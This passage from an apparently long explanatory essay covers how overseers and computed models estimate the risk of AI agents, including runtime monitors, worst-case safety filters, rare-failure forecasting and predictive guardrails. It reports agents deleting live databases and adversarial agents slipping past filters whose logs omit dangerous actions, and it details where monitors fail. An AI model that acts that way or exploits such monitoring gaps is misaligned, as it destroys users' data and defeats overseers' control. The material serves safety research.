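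In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed those experiments and found that much of the effect came from a minority of participants who gave very low answers, while most answered near the stated total. In a new experiment, 200 people explained their answers, and those who mentioned the 58% showed no effect. Some of the others had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them, which gives about 8%.

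Simple aids reduced the error. In the flea problem, the gap between the two groups fell from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.23 when people saw a pie chart, and to zero when they had first solved a similar addition problem about car owners. The aids worked less well on other problems. In a problem with 21 causes and no stated total, a pie chart reduced the gap only from 1.39 standard deviations to 0.87. In a problem with two causes, practice at addition reduced it from 0.85 to 0.37.

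These experiments come closer to measuring accuracy than most others, because the total had a known value. But people answered on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", so an answer slightly below the 58% mark wasn't necessarily a mistake.

When overseers label runs, the minority who answer wrongly matter more than the average answer. Suppose a risk report lists seven ways a run could reach danger, each with a 2% probability, and no run can fail in more than one of them. The total is 14%, so the answer at α = 10% is yes. If eight overseers in ten add the figures and two average them and get 2%, a majority vote still gives the right label, but a fifth of the labels will be wrong if each run gets only one overseer, so the report should state the 14% total.

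### A poor question, rewritten

| Wording | Evidence and what it measured | Direction of the effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds instead of percentages | Forecasting Research Institute: estimates | Far lower estimates | High that answers changed; low that odds alone were the cause |
| Frequencies instead of percentages | Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor: estimates and decisions; McCloy and colleagues: accuracy | Lower estimates but more alarm; no reliable gain in accuracy | Moderate |
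| More options for small probabilities | Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor: estimates | Lower estimates | Moderate; effect on accuracy unknown |
| Numbers instead of words | Mandel and Irwin: agreement with the intended meaning | Closer agreement | Moderate |
| Asking about cases not yet harmed | McCloy and colleagues: accuracy | More correct answers | Moderate when the risk per step is known; low when overseers must estimate it |
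| Stating a risk over a longer period | Six experiments from 2020: choices | More protective choices | High for choices; effect on accuracy unknown |
| Listing causes without numbers | Tversky and Koehler: estimates | Usually higher estimates | Moderate; accuracy depends on what people would have forgotten |
| Listing causes with small probabilities | Ingendahl and colleagues: judgements compared with a known total | Lower judgements, largely from a minority | High for the effect; moderate for the remedies |

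Only the row on cases not yet harmed describes a wording that clearly made answers more accurate. It can still improve a question such as this one, which an overseer might get about an agent that has just run into a credential error:

> Could this agent do something dangerous if we let it carry on?

This asks only whether danger is possible, and leaves out the horizon, the safeguards and the meaning of "dangerous". A better version would be:

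> You have read this session up to the credential error. Imagine 1,000 runs of the agent that continue from this point for 100 more tool calls. Nobody steps in, and the current permission checks stay on. A run reaches danger at the first tool call that makes live customer data unavailable, unless someone responsible for that data asked for the deletion. A blocked or failed attempt does not count, but a successful deletion counts even if someone later restores the data. The agent might fix the error, stop and ask for help, or work on something else. It might also delete a database, overwrite live records, or cause danger in a way not listed here. In 400 earlier sessions with the same error, 12 reached danger within 100 calls. (1) How many of the 1,000 runs will reach danger during calls 1 to 50? (2) How many of the runs still safe after call 50 will reach danger during calls 51 to 100? (3)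 Is the sum of your two answers your best estimate of how many of the 1,000 runs reach danger within 100 calls? If not, please change your answers. You may use decimals, such as 0.5 for one run in 2,000. (4) Do you think someone should pause the agent now?

An overseer might answer 40 to the first part. That leaves 960 safe runs, and if the overseer expects 30 of those to reach danger, the total is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. The developer records a no at α = 10% or a yes at α = 5%. The question omits α, and an overseer who wants a pause can say so in part 4 without inflating the estimate.

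The wording uses counts because they make part 2 easy to ask, not because frequencies improve accuracy by themselves. The list includes both safe and dangerous outcomes, without probabilities. The only risk figure comes from similar sessions, so any overseers it influences at least start from a relevant base rate.

The rewritten question combines findings from separate experiments, most of them unrelated to AI, so it needs its own test. A developer could choose 200 points from recorded sessions and estimate the true risk at each by continuing the session from there many times in a sandbox. The developer could then randomly give overseers either the rewritten question or one that asks for a single percentage. The wording whose labels have the lower average loss at α is better, even if overseers find the other easier to answer.

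## Dividing the judgement between people and computation

Better wording helps overseers use the evidence they have, but it doesn't show how often an agent fails. Another approach is to ask people only what counts as danger and whether it has occurred, and to estimate the probability with a statistical model or repeated runs. People then make the value judgements, which measurement can't settle, and don't have to work out how small risks compound over many steps.

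### Turning runs into a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* illustrates this approach with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe one.
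2. The robot does its task many times while a program counts how often it moves from each state to each other state. In the example, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" turned the stove on, which gives a probability of 17%. The program can also add one to the count of every move the expert considers possible, so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.
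3. These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The model checker PRISM uses it to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe from now on. The usual calculation has no step limit, but the chain can also give the probability for a fixed horizon.
4. The monitor intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold, θ. With θ at 0.9, which corresponds to α = 10%, a probability of 0.86 triggers a warning in the agent's prompt.

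The researchers first tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

| θ | Monitor warns if the risk is above | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 75% |
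| 0.7 | 30% | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds | 100% |

At α = 10%, the monitor would warn more readily than in the last row, so it would warn at least once in every safe drive. Its estimates could still be right, because a drive with a 40% risk usually ends safely. But the researchers didn't compare the stated probabilities with how often danger followed, so the monitor's calibration is unknown.

In the household tests, the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

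| Response to a warning | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Ask the agent to reconsider, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 94% but also cut completed tasks by 82%. Much of its safety therefore came from stopping nearly everything. Asking the agent to reconsider was a better compromise, cutting unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%.

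The researchers built each chain from only 30 runs. By their analysis, getting within ten percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs in the household tasks, and an error of ten points is as large as the threshold when α = 10%.

### A ceiling for every agent behind a filter

A Markov chain learned from one agent may not describe its replacement. To avoid this problem, Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, put a filter between the agent and its tools that blocks certain actions in certain states. They then calculate the highest risk that any agent could create with the remaining actions.

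The calculation works backwards from the end of the horizon. With no steps left, the risk V₀ is 1 if danger has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. With k steps left in a safe state s, the risk is

V_k(s) = max over allowed actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a deletion token each time it searches. Each token allows one deletion, which has a 20% chance of destroying live data. With one step left, the worst-case risk is 20% with a token and zero without one. With two steps left, an agent without a token has a risk of 10% × 20% = 2%. With three steps left, its risk is 10% × 20% + 90% × 2% = 3.8%. The calculation has to cover an agent that deletes whenever it can, even though one that never deletes anything has no risk.

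Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and then use the most dangerous values consistent with those logs. This method is very cautious when danger is rare. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them dangerous, and the model has 100 such state-action pairs. If 10,000 logged uses of the action caused no danger, their formula still puts the upper limit on the risk at about 2% per use. The simple bound from clean runs would be about 0.08%, even if it had to hold for all 100 pairs at once.

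In a test on a small grid, where the researchers could calculate the true risk, the filter's certificate gave an upper bound of 7.2% on the risk over 16 steps. The true worst case was 0.9%. Across 200 sets of logs, the true risk never exceeded the certificate. A certificate below α is therefore evidence that the risk is below α, but one above α leaves the question open. At α = 5%, for example, the 7.2% certificate wouldn't settle the question, although the true risk was below 5%.

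The caution was useful in a simulated file system whose logs contained no examples of the dangerous actions. A model that treated the logs as complete gave those actions a probability of zero, and an adversary caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats an action it has never seen in a given state as completely uncertain, and blocks it if it could lead to harm. It stopped the adversary while blocking only 4.2% of the state-action pairs. They also tested the filter on a scripted agent and six versions of small language models. One of them had caused harm in 85% of its runs without the filter, but none did in 1,050 runs with it.

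### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer may want to know the risk over 100,000 uses after testing only 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic for making this extrapolation. The method relies on the fact that even a question that almost always gets a safe answer has some small probability of getting a dangerous one. Researchers can calculate this probability for a specific answer directly from the model's word probabilities, so they don't need a million attempts to measure a one-in-a-million chance.

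The method takes the ten questions with the highest probabilities and extends the trend. If p is the highest probability expected among n questions, then ln(−ln p) falls roughly in a straight line as ln n rises. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and does so again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast for the highest probability is therefore about 1 in 460 among 10,000 questions and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

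The formula for cumulative risk then gives the probability of at least one dangerous answer, with each question treated as a step that has its own hazard. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the total risk from 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average, so the true risk behind a forecast of 1% could easily be 0.05% or 20%. Such a forecast is too imprecise for a threshold of 1%, but it is still useful as a warning about a failure that no test has shown.

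Forecasts of the risk from the most dangerous question were too low about a third of the time. The researchers assumed that later questions would resemble the test questions, and they didn't study the effect of changes in users' behaviour. Their questions were also separate from one another, unlike the successive actions of an agent.

### A person who only presses stop

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask even less of people in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches a robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe. A program saves the state at each stop and later warns when the robot gets too close to a saved state.

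*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses the ranks of past cases, sets the threshold for "too close". Suppose the person has stopped 30 runs. The program measures the distance from each saved state to the nearest other one and sorts these distances. For a miss rate of at most 10%, it uses the 28th smallest as the threshold, because 90% of 31 (the 30 saved states plus a new one) is 27.9, which rounds up to 28. If the next unsafe state comes from the same distribution as the others, it will fall within that distance of a saved state at least 90% of the time. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 stops.

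In an experiment, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated drone flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. The program learned from some of the flights, and its average miss rate on the rest stayed within the promised limit.

This guarantee covers only the runs the person would have stopped, and puts no limit on false alarms. Suppose 1% of runs are unsafe, and the program warns in 90% of unsafe runs and 20% of safe runs. The risk after a warning is then only about 4%, so at α = 10% the right answer is still no.

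The guarantee also depends on the robot, its starting conditions and the person's standards staying the same. When Feldman and colleagues trained the program on drone flights from one side of a room, it missed many more collisions as flights from the other side became more common. When a quarter of the training flights came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near the guaranteed 5%.

Acting on the warnings can also change where failures happen. A drone controller crashed in 52% of flights. After the researchers set it to avoid the suspected unsafe states, it still crashed in 32%, often at the corners of obstacles, where the program hadn't learned to predict danger. Switching to a backup controller that followed earlier safe flights reduced the crash rate to 14%.

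Feldman and colleagues suggest keeping separate sets of stops for two people with different standards, and giving a warning when either set would trigger one. They claim only that their program reproduces a person's stops, including the mistaken ones, so it doesn't need a true definition of safety.

By contrast, the SABRE algorithm in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) needs every label to be correct. It guarantees that an agent never takes an unsafe action, even while learning. It keeps a set of candidate rules for what is safe, discards any that contradict a label, and allows only behaviour that is safe under all the remaining rules. It also assumes that the true rule is in the original set and that the agent knows at least one safe way to behave.

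A single wrong label permanently removes the true rule. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 500 labels are all correct is 0.7%. Bennett and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't apply to overseers' answers about probabilities, which are often wrong when the probability is near α.

### Predictions that don't make agents safer

A language model can also forecast the result of an agent's proposed action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with four models, on digital office work and simulated household tasks, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In one version, the agent could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In another, a gate blocked actions that were forecast to be dangerous and made the agent propose something else. The next table compares agents without forecasts to agents behind the gate. The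 first two result columns are scores out of 100 for the office work, and the last is the share of household runs that researchers could confirm as both successful and safe.

| Model | Office safety | Office completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
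| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate improved safety in the office tasks for all four models, but safe success in the household tasks fell for three of them. It also used about six times as much text processing in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks. Optional forecasts lowered the office safety score for two of the four models.

The forecasts became less reliable further ahead. The researchers asked seven models whether a particular action would break a safety rule. The models forecast up to six actions ahead in office work and three in household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first. Beyond the first action, several models caught far fewer of the dangerous ones. Their overall accuracy fell less because most actions were harmless.

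Each forecast covered only one specific action, so no single forecast answers whether danger will occur *within* six actions. Answering yes if any of the six forecasts is yes would accumulate their false alarms. If each forecast wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, 26% of safe six-action runs would get a yes, as would nearly all safe 100-action runs.

Blocking actions can make a guardrail look safer even when its forecasts are wrong. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts for Qwen3.5, so that the gate treated safe actions as dangerous and dangerous ones as safe, the office safety score rose to 90.1 but task completion fell to 13.7. The agent probably broke fewer rules because it got so little done.

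Although these results concern forecasts written by language models, not probabilities calculated from repeated runs, they show that a guardrail's safety score isn't enough to determine whether its probabilities are right.

### Judging one deletion and computing twenty

If there are too few runs to estimate the probability of failure by counting failures, a developer can have an overseer judge the risk at each opportunity for danger and a computer combine those risks over the set number of steps.

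Suppose an agent is about to clean up old files, and similar sessions contain about 20 deletions in 100 tool calls. The overseer thinks each deletion has a 1% chance of destroying live data. The computer calculates 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%, so the label at α = 10% is yes. An overseer who just repeated the 1% figure would have answered no.

The computer can't correct the 1% itself. The table shows what happens if the true hazard is three times lower or higher.

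| Deletions in 100 calls | True hazard 0.33% | Overseer's 1% | True hazard 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 18% | 46% |
| 100 | 28% | 63% | 95% |

A threefold error in the hazard causes nearly a threefold error in the cumulative risk when that risk is small. The error shrinks as a ratio when the risk is high, because the risk can't exceed 100%. Tripling a small hazard still roughly cubes the probability of finishing without a failure, which falls from 37% to about 5% in the example with 100 deletions.

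A threefold error can change the label only if the computed risk is close to α, which at α = 10% means between about 3.5% and 27%. The developer could mark cases in that range as undecided and test them with repeated runs. The 5-deletion and 20-deletion sessions in the table would both need these runs, while the 100-deletion session is labelled yes in every column.

An error in the number of opportunities has a similar effect. If the agent makes twice as many deletions as expected and each is three times as risky, the true cumulative risk is almost six times the estimate, as long as both are small. A threefold error may be optimistic, since the students who compared causes of death were usually much further off. If the developer has records of several hundred similar deletions, counting how many went wrong is probably better than asking someone to guess.

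### Showing the total risk to an operator

A computed risk can also help a person decide what to do. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making*, tested this with novices who judged flight routes through storms. All participants saw weather radar images that were 15 minutes old. Some also saw the probability that the route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes.

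The US aviation regulator recommends the 20-mile distance that defines danger, the computer calculates the probability of danger over a fixed horizon, and the operator chooses the route. This division of work is close to the one proposed for AI overseers. Parmar and Thomas argue that people probably can't estimate such a risk accurately without help, because both the storms and the aircraft are moving.

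The study compared the radar images alone with three versions of the tool. One was about as accurate as current weather models, one was as accurate as might soon be possible, and one was more accurate than current technology could achieve. Participants relied on the tool and performed better as a result. The task was simplified, so the results don't show how much experienced pilots would benefit.

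How the probability is presented may matter too. In an earlier study that Parmar and Thomas describe, pilots saw probabilities for separate areas of a weather map and had to work out the risk of the whole route themselves. They still underestimated the risk and flew through areas they should have avoided. For overseers of AI agents, a single probability of failure over the next 100 tool calls should be easier to use than 100 separate warnings.

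Relying on a computed failure probability will improve an operator's decisions only if the probability is well calibrated. An operator who trusts an estimate of 4% when it should be 40% may do worse than someone with no estimate at all.

### What computation cannot repair

A model can leave out a fact that affects the risk. If its states don't record whether an agent has found a deletion token, it will give the same probability of failure to a harmless session and a dangerous one. Baheri and Wei tested whether logs can reveal such gaps by leaving out whether the agent had confirmation for its task. A statistical test detected a problem in four of the seven state-action pairs it could check. They warn that passing the test doesn't show that a model is complete. Small gaps also add up over many steps, so if missing facts can raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points per step, the bound over 100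 steps may have to rise by ten percentage points.

Considering several theories at once helps only if one of them is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing the theory with the highest product of its plausibility and its predicted probability of harm. Suppose three theories have plausibilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 40%. The weighted average is about 6%, but the method chooses the third theory and uses 40% as its bound on the risk. With enough data, the true risk will be no higher than this bound, provided the true theory was on the list from the start.

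A correct calculation can become out of date when conditions change. Baheri and Wei's certificate still holds if the AI model changes, because it covers every agent behind the filter, but not if the tools, permissions or environment change.

No calculation can correct a wrong definition of danger. Suppose a developer repeats a session like the one at PocketOS 10,000 times in a sandbox. The agent deletes the live database in 800 runs, and the data is permanently lost in ten of them. If danger means deletion, its estimated probability is 8%, which is above the threshold of α = 1%. If danger means permanent loss, the estimate is 0.1%, which is below it. More runs would make both estimates more precise, but someone would still have to decide whether a day without the database counts as danger.
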